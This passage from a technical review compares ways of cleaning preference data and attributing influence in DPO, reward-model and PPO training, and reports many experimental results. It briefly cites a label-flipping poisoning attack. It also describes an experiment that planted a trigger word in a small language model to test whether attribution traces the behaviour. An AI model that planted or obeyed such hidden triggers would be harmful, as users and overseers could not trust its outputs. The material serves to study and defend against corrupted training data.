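The gold reward falls with each further deletion, while the win-tie rate always suggests that cleaning helped. Across all 13 methods on UltraFeedback, the average win-tie rate was 0.643, but only three methods raised the gold reward. A tie rate of 29% would produce that average even if cleaning made no difference. The disagreement is even larger with CPO, a variant of DPO, on HelpSteer2, where majority voting had a win-tie rate of 0.705 but the gold reward dropped from 6.920 to 4.305.

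For methods that delete an adjustable share of the data, the main results also show only the best of four settings. On UltraFeedback, the reported setting for the reward gap has the highest win-tie rate, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it has the highest gold reward. Choosing settings by their test results somewhat inflates these methods' scores. Majority voting has no such setting, so its results are more trustworthy.

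### Why deletion usually beats flipping

Yeh and Li tested deletion and flipping with five ways of flagging comparisons. Deletion gave a higher gold reward than flipping in 16 of the 20 pairings of method and dataset. Compared with no cleaning, deletion raised the gold reward in 13 of the 20 pairings, while flipping raised it in only three.

Part of the reason is that many flagged comparisons have problems other than a reversed label. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 comparisons that lost the majority vote and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product information. Answers to such prompts tend to be generic or made up, and flipping the label trains the policy to prefer a different bad answer. Some flagged labels were also correct. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues found that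 the quality of the text in a dataset affects DPO more than RLHF with a separate reward model, so keeping bad answers may be particularly harmful here.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also supports this explanation. It builds a DPO dataset using several filters, one of which removes comparisons whose chosen answer has a lower reward than the rejected one. This filter improved the final mixture, but filtering by quality and task generally helped more, and no single filter beat the existing Tülu dataset. Fixing labels alone may therefore achieve little, even if an influence score accurately finds the wrong ones.

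However, PrefCleanBench may exaggerate the disadvantage of flipping, because it first trains policies to imitate the chosen answers in the cleaned data. A mistaken flip therefore teaches the policy to imitate the worse answer before DPO also rewards it. Flipping labels only for the DPO stage would avoid this imitation. Xiao and Aranguri cleaned only the DPO data in their OLMo 2 experiment, and flipping worked better than deletion.

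Correcting the training loss is an alternative to both treatments. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, train reward models on single answers labelled good or bad, and use a few trusted labels to estimate how likely each of the other labels is to be wrong. If good and bad labels have the same error rate $\eta$, the corrected loss is

$$\tilde\ell = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell_{\text{recorded}} - \eta\,\ell_{\text{opposite}}}{1-2\eta}$$

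Averaged over the random errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. At $\eta = 0.2$, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the opposite label gets −0.33. At $\eta = 0.4$, the weights are 3 and −2, so a few wrong labels can have a large effect. Pan and colleagues prove that the correction is unbiased if the estimated error rates are right, and report better policies as well as better reward models. The method keeps every answer in the dataset, so, like flipping, it can't fix a bad prompt.

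### From cleaned comparisons to PPO

The PrefCleanBench policies were trained without a separate reward model. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had already tested data cleaning with one, training a reward model on cleaned comparisons and then using it to train a policy with PPO. They trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic-HH data in different random orders and averaged each comparison's reward gap across the ten. The average was negative for about a quarter of the comparisons, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average, even though they had been trained on the opposite label.

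These averages identified bad labels well. GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of the labels in the 500 validation comparisons with the lowest averages, compared with 54% for averages near zero and 96% for the 500 highest. A reward model trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest averages did worse than chance, and flipping those labels made it useful. At 16% agreement, most flips are probably correct. Flipping does little good when barely half the flagged labels are wrong, as in the survey by Min and colleagues.

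Wang and colleagues then ran PPO without a KL penalty. The policy moved away from its starting point at a steady rate with reward models trained on flipped or softened labels, but rapidly and erratically late in training with the ordinary reward model. GPT-4-turbo judged the policies from the cleaned data to be clearly better on harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on 100 helpfulness prompts. The researchers did not test deleting the same comparisons, so we can't tell from this experiment whether deleting them or changing their labels is better for PPO.

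The ordinary reward model was also more accurate than the cleaned ones on the original validation set, which contained the same kinds of error as the training set. A developer who selected reward models by that accuracy would have chosen the one that produced the worse policy.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, provide stronger evidence because they compared their filter with random deletion. They train an initial reward model on all the data and use it to score both answers in each comparison. They then keep the comparisons with the largest absolute score gaps, called preference differences, and train a new reward model on them for PPO. The absolute gap does not depend on which answer the label favours, so the filter removes close comparisons but keeps those where the initial model scores the rejected answer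 much higher.

Their theoretical argument for this is weak. Let $\Delta$ be the reward gap and $p=\sigma(\Delta)$ the probability that a person prefers the better answer. Training on one label instead of the true probability changes the loss by $(1-p)\Delta$. Lin and colleagues average the squares of $1-p$ and $\Delta$ separately and multiply the results, which is valid only if the two squares are uncorrelated, but $p$ is computed from $\Delta$. Without that step, the change in loss is zero for evenly matched answers and largest at $\Delta \approx 1.28$, where 78% of people prefer the better answer. The formula therefore does not justify deleting the closest comparisons first.

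The experiments are more convincing. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on 40 to 100% of about 120,000 Anthropic-HH comparisons, and GPT-4 judged each policy's answers against the dataset's chosen answers on 512 prompts. The table gives the best win rate for each kind of subset:

| Policy | All data | Random subset | Filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, PPO | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
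| Llama-2-7B, PPO | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B, PPO | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

The best random and filtered subsets differ in size, but the filter also beat random deletion at nearly every equal size tested with PPO. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gaps of 6 to 11 points between filtered and random subsets are unlikely to be due to chance differences between prompts. Variation between training runs could still account for part of the gaps.

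Filtering improved the policies but hardly changed the reward models' accuracy. It raised the average probability that the reward models gave to the recorded labels, so the scores of paired responses were further apart. This fits the finding by Razin and colleagues on reward variance, but some of the gain may come only from stronger optimization at the same KL penalty.

### Are hard comparisons worth keeping?

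Researchers disagree about whether to drop comparisons that are difficult for a model. Gao, Li and colleagues argue for dropping them, even when their labels are correct, in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025). They split the training data in half at random three times and train a DPO model on each half. A comparison's difficulty score is its average loss under the three models that were not trained on it. Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easier half of UltraFeedback, in order from easiest to hardest.

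This score needs no target set and is a natural alternative to an influence score. Selective DPO deletes all high-loss comparisons, while a developer using influence scores would delete only those that raise the target-set loss.

Gao and colleagues checked whether the hard comparisons were just mislabelled by flipping the labels of the hardest 40% in a smaller dataset. Performance still dropped when training reached them. They think these comparisons exceed the model's capacity. Consistent with this, the best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. If the pattern continues, larger models would gain less from filtering out hard comparisons.

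Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, agree that hard comparisons, whose two answers have nearly equal ratings, harm DPO, but disagree that developers should discard them. Their method, MixDPO, trains the policy on the easier comparisons with DPO, then fine-tunes it to imitate the chosen answers in the 7,387 hardest. They reason that a comparison can contain a good answer even if its two answers differ too little to learn from. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) gives another reason to keep hard comparisons in reasoning tasks, where a rejected answer with a sophisticated but flawed argument can teach fine distinctions late in training.

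Pang and colleagues also retested Selective DPO. Both papers report win rates for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, with and without a correction for answer length:

| Method | Gao et al., corrected | Gao et al., raw | Pang et al., corrected | Pang et al., raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Selective DPO | 24.9% | 25.3% | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| MixDPO | – | – | 14.4% | 36.7% |

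The papers use different judges, so results can only be compared within each paper. In the retest, the raw win rate nearly doubled but the length-corrected one fell slightly, which suggests that Selective DPO mainly made the answers longer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been preference-tuned, Selective DPO had a length-corrected win rate of only 3.3%, against 19.5% for ordinary DPO. A poorly suited training setup may explain the low score, but the result shows that the gains don't automatically carry over to another starting model.

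MixDPO isn't clearly better either. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 16.6% on Arena-Hard, against 20.4% for DPO. It is also very sensitive to how many comparisons count as hard. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold so that about half the dataset counted as hard, the corrected win rate fell from 14.4% to 3.8%, about the same as before preference tuning. The long final stage of imitation probably undid most of DPO's effect.

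Neither paper shows that a small margin makes a comparison good or bad in itself. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) instead estimates how much a particular model could still learn from each comparison, and reports that selecting data this way produces better policies than existing selection metrics do. This estimate is closer to what an influence score measures, since both depend on the current model.

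### Random and perfect deletion as controls

A policy trained on cleaned data is trained without the flagged comparisons, and it also gets less training than a policy trained on all the data. Separating these two effects requires comparing it with a policy trained on a random subset the same size as the cleaned data.

PrefCleanBench has no such control, which makes its results for prompt tags hard to interpret. The methods that use these tags keep about 6,000 of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic-HH without looking at the labels, which cuts DPO training from about 2,500 steps to 94. Selecting complex prompts still raised the gold reward from 6.001 to 6.720, and selecting varied prompts raised it to 6.770. Both gains were larger than those from most of the methods that look for wrong labels. Complex prompts may be better training data, but the shorter training may also have ended before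 the policy overoptimized. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates can peak after a quarter of an epoch.

The effect of random deletion is hard to predict. It made the policy worse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but in Lin and colleagues' experiments, the best random subset improved the Mistral policy by 4.5 points over the full data. A filter that found nothing useful could therefore have produced the same gain.

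*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing which answers to label in online DPO, where the policy keeps writing new answers and a judge labels some of them. One method selected prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs with a large implicit reward margin. The other picked pairs at random. With the same number of labels, the first method had no consistent advantage in win rate, although each round took about 20 times as long. The paper didn't test deleting bad labels from a fixed dataset, so its result doesn't predict that influence-based deletion will fail. It does mean that a plausible selection rule needs to be tested against random selection.

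These results also give a reason to run the random control more than once. With Gemma-2B and a safety reward model as the judge, random selection lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs, while the selection method left accuracy almost unchanged. With that much variation, a single random run could have reversed the conclusion. In other settings, win rates exceeded 90% while benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points, so a developer should check general ability as well as preference.

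Yao and colleagues had three evaluators rate 54,236 of a Mistral model's own answers and kept the 1,871 that were rated consistently high or consistently low. They then trained the model on these with KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. Averaged over four runs, the trained model scored 7.50 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, compared with 7.10 after training on the same number of randomly chosen answers. The untuned model scored 7.41, so most of the gap arose because training on random answers made the model worse.

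An oracle filter, one with perfect information about which labels to trust, shows how much cleaning could achieve at best. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses this control in a setting where some users label carefully and others carelessly. It trains DPO policies on answers from different pairs of language models:

| Models that wrote the answers | No filter | Estimated filter | Oracle filter |
|---|---|---|---|
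| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 7B | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Perfect filtering raised the win rate by 7 to 9 points each time. The estimated filter captured most of that gain when one of the two models writing the answers was much stronger, because careless labels are then easier to detect. When the same model wrote both answers, the estimated filter could not distinguish careful users from careless ones and did not raise the win rate.

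## Attribution inside reinforcement learning

No published study appears to have deleted the comparisons that attribution flagged, retrained the reward model, and then used it for PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias stop at the reward model, as do Min and colleagues, and the studies that go on to PPO use other filters. *GradAlign* (2026), which selects training data for reinforcement learning, describes the value of influence-based pruning for online policy training as largely unexplored. Researchers have instead applied attribution to the answers a policy generates during its training, and several report better policies.

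### From a comparison to a PPO policy

The effect of a label on the reward model is easy to calculate. Let $\Delta$ be the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Flipping the label changes the gradient of the loss by exactly $\nabla\Delta$, however confident the reward model is. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a study of how an attacker could steer a model by flipping labels, warns that this gives no comparable guarantee about the final policy, which also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the KL penalty and the kind of policy.

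PPO makes attribution even harder because it runs in a loop. A small change in the reward model changes the first update, which changes the answers the policy writes next and therefore which of the reward model's errors matter. Because of the reinforcement learning stage, Li and colleagues scored comparisons only through the reward model. The policy-level score derived earlier avoids the loop only by assuming that training reaches the exact optimum.

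A developer could still run the experiment by deleting comparisons based on their ordinary influence scores, retraining the reward model and running PPO as usual. Testing best-of-$n$ would be even easier, because the developer would only have to rescore the same sampled answers with the reward models from before and after cleaning.

### Adding relabelled answers to the reward model's data

The closest published experiment adds data instead of deleting it. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, trained three reward models on Anthropic-HH and used their average score to train a 7-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO. From the answers that the policy wrote along the way, they took the half on which the reward models disagreed most. They then kept the half of those with the most helpful influence scores. GPT-4 rated this quarter of the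 answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained the reward models to match the ratings and ran PPO again. A 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward:

| Policy | 2B reward models, helpful | 2B, harmless | 7B reward models, helpful | 7B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| PPO after relabelling a random quarter | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
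| PPO after relabelling the selected quarter | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The selected answers were much more useful than random ones, and dropping either selection step made the policy worse. But the target answers for the influence scores came from the helpful and harmless test sets, and the researchers evaluated the policy on the same two tasks, which may have inflated the advantage over random selection. GPT-4 also supplied new information, so the gains are weak evidence of what deletion alone would achieve.

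Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment after flipping 20% of the original labels. With the smaller reward models, ordinary PPO left the policy at 0.51 on helpful prompts, lower than before training. The policy trained with relabelled answers still reached 0.75. Random label errors can therefore make a policy worse under PPO, at least with a weak reward model. The paper's GPT-4 comparisons can't confirm this, because three of the four sets of win, tie and loss rates for the noisy data are identical to rates the paper reports for clean data.

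### Filtering what the policy writes

Work on attribution inside PPO began with *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Standard influence methods assume a fixed dataset, which PPO doesn't have. Hu and colleagues therefore analyze each training round separately, because within a round PPO trains on a fixed batch of the policy's recent actions. For a language model, each action adds a piece of text to what came before.

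PPO gives each action an advantage, $\hat A$, which estimates how much better it was than the policy's average action in the same situation. For round $k$, the target is

$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_k}\big[\hat A(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a|s)\big]$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $\pi_k$ the policy at the start of the round. Raising $f$ makes better-than-average actions more probable. With positive scores marking harmful data, the influence of a record $z$ is the negative dot product of the gradient of $f$ and the gradient of the PPO objective for $z$, added up over the updates that use $z$.

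The most harmful records had inaccurate advantage estimates. Hu and colleagues measured the true advantages in a simple navigation game by replaying it many times from each position. Many of the harmful records had an estimate with the wrong sign, so PPO was reinforcing poor moves or discouraging good ones. Hu and colleagues filter out harmful records in every round before the policy trains on them, and report faster training and higher returns on control tasks and in a language-model experiment.

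*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applies the idea to reasoning with a method called I-PPO. It measures influence on the loss over a validation set of human-written solutions. At each step, I-PPO deletes every sampled answer whose PPO gradient points away from the direction that would lower this loss, and gives more weight to the remaining answers whose gradients align most closely with that direction. The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, so the method uses no human comparisons.

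They tested five language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average gain over ordinary PPO, in percentage points, on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), Olympiad physics (OlympiadBench) and everyday reasoning (ECQA):

| Dataset | Share of sampled answers correct | Most common answer correct | At least one answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +8.3 | +2.8 | +1.5 |
| OlympiadBench | +6.3 | +3.4 | +2.4 |
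| ECQA | +7.4 | +3.3 | +1.6 |

Most of the improvement is in consistency: the filtered policies answer correctly more often, mainly on questions that ordinary PPO policies already got right in some attempts. I-PPO was significantly better than the baselines in 36 of 45 settings, but the standard errors come from five runs of the trained model. These were apparently repeated rounds of sampling, not training, in which case the standard errors leave out the variation between training runs.

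On the smallest model, deleting a random half of the answers worked worse than I-PPO, so the gain doesn't come just from training on less data. However, I-PPO has access to human solutions during reinforcement learning, unlike ordinary PPO. Scoring takes about 0.12 seconds per answer, or about a minute for each batch of 512. I-PPO recovers this time later, because it deletes more answers as training goes on and stops when no answers with a helpful score remain.

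Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the reasoning in answers that reached the correct result. Its labels matched human judgement in 93 of 100 cases. Flawed or nonsensical reasoning and skipped steps were more common among the deleted answers, which had harmful influence scores. The filter can therefore catch some answers that are rewarded despite poor reasoning.

### Effects on later rounds

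Scoring each round separately misses part of an answer's influence. *BXRL* (2026), a review of ways to explain behaviour learned through reinforcement learning, points out that an update could help mainly by leading the policy to collect better data in later rounds. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this longer-term influence. In its simulated moon-landing example, an action that steadies the craft looks harmful in the short term but improves the policy after several more rounds.

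Hu and colleagues had avoided tracing influence through sampling because a random draw has no derivative. The probability of each draw does have one, however, and RL-IF uses it. Let $\delta_t^{(j)}$ be the shift in the policy's parameters, after update $j$ of round $t$, that results from removing one record in an earlier round. To first order,

$$\delta_t^{(j)} = A_t^{(j)}\,\delta_t^{(j-1)} + B_t^{(j)}\,\delta_t^{(0)}$$

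The matrix $A_t^{(j)}$ equals $I - \eta H$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $H$ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch. It describes how later updates shrink or amplify the shift with the data held fixed. The matrix $B_t^{(j)}$ contains the derivative of the log-probability of the sampled data and describes how a shifted policy would have collected different data.

Liu and colleagues found that the second term hardly matters in their tests. They trained simulated walking robots for two rounds, removed various subsets of the data and retrained, with new sampling in the second round. They then correlated the predicted and actual effects:

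| Score | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot products (TracIn) | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.192 | 0.218 |

This would help anyone hoping to trace a comparison through PPO, but the sampling effect can occur only once in two rounds. The paper also proves that ignoring the sampling term causes a relative error of at most $e^{\alpha}H^{\alpha}-1$ over $H$ later rounds, if the learning rate falls in proportion to the number of rounds. Here $\alpha$ depends on the learning rate and on how sharply the loss and the sampling probabilities vary. Over five rounds, the bound is 30% if $\alpha = 0.1$, but more than 1,200% if $\alpha = 1$. Liu and colleagues say it is an open question when the sampling effect becomes dominant. Even the better scores predict the effect of removing data rather poorly, with correlations of only about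 0.2.

A weak prediction can still be useful for filtering. Liu and colleagues' method, RINSE, trains for up to five rounds, scores all the data from those rounds and deletes the most harmful records. It then returns to the starting policy and trains again on the remaining data. On six control tasks, RINSE needed about 43% fewer samples than standard PPO to reach the same performance. Because it trains twice, it took slightly more time than standard PPO on two of the tasks. Liu and colleagues also trained GPT-Neo, an older 2.7-billion-parameter language model, to write less toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. RINSE reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as the filter from Hu and colleagues.

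### Does the score find the answers responsible?

A filter can improve training without finding the answers that caused a particular behaviour. Nautiyal tests this with BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for checking attribution in reinforcement learning. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A short round of supervised training introduced the association, and a bonus reward for some early answers containing "QZXBT" then strengthened it. The rewarded answers were a cause of the behaviour, because removing them and retraining reduced it by 15 to 35 percentage points in a closely matched earlier experiment. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

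Nautiyal used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others. He first gave all the answers from a training step the same attribution score. About 40% of the answers the attribution methods flagged were rewarded ones, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, gave 39 to 42%. In GRPO, a group whose answers all get the same reward produces no update, and the bonus created differences in reward within groups that had none. Both rankings therefore mostly picked out the steps in which the model had learned anything. Among those steps, every method did about as well as chance.

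Scoring answers individually did not settle the matter. Nautiyal sampled new answers from a checkpoint of each of three training runs, and measured how well two rankings separated answers that contained the trigger word from those that did not. After adjusting for how probable the policy found each answer, he got these AUCs, where 0.5 is chance:

| Training run | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
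|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Attribution relies on the direction of the gradient, which beat gradient size only in the second run. When Nautiyal sampled another set of answers from the same checkpoint, its AUC fell from 0.624 to 0.526. A researcher with a single run could have concluded that either direction or size was better, depending on the run.

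The experiment covers one small model and one artificial behaviour, and by this checkpoint most sampled answers contained the trigger word, which makes the answers harder to separate. A narrower test was more encouraging, because the gradient for the trigger word alone pointed in the expected direction in all three runs, provided the target also came from real answers containing that word. In a whole answer's gradient, the other words probably obscure this signal.

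I-PPO and RINSE both beat random deletion, so their scores contain some useful information. But neither paper reports a test against deletion by gradient size, so some of the benefit could come from removing unusually large updates, which would not require attribution.

### Why a biased reward survives the filter

The filter that Hu and colleagues use takes its target from the same advantages that PPO trains on. If these come from a biased reward model, the target has the same bias. The three-answer example from earlier shows the consequence. There, answer C is the worst but has the highest proxy reward. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per answer and PPO estimates the advantages exactly. The influence of a single sampled answer at the start of training is then:

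| Sampled answer | Advantage under the proxy | Influence, proxy target | Influence, true-quality target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.068 | −0.0023 | −0.0050 |
| B | −0.072 | −0.0025 | −0.0053 |
| C | +0.088 | −0.0002 | +0.0009 |

When its target is the proxy, the filter rates all three answers as helpful and deletes nothing, although it would delete C if its target were true quality. Such a filter can correct bad advantage estimates, but it can't detect errors in the reward. It may even help the policy learn the bias faster.

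A target from another source can avoid this problem. In I-PPO, if we ignore the smaller terms in the PPO loss, the influence of an answer $y$ at the start of an update is

$$\mathcal{I}(y) = -\hat A(y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)^\top\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t|x_t)\big]$$

where $y_t$ is a human-written solution to the validation problem $x_t$. I-PPO therefore deletes a well-rewarded answer if making it more probable would make the human solutions less probable. If a reward model overrated long answers and the human solutions were concise, this might remove some of the answers that teach the policy to ramble. The reward model would go on overrating the long answers that remained, and would do so again in the next round. Shu and colleagues used a reward based on correct final answers, so their experiments don't show whether the filter could keep up with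 a bias learned from human comparisons.
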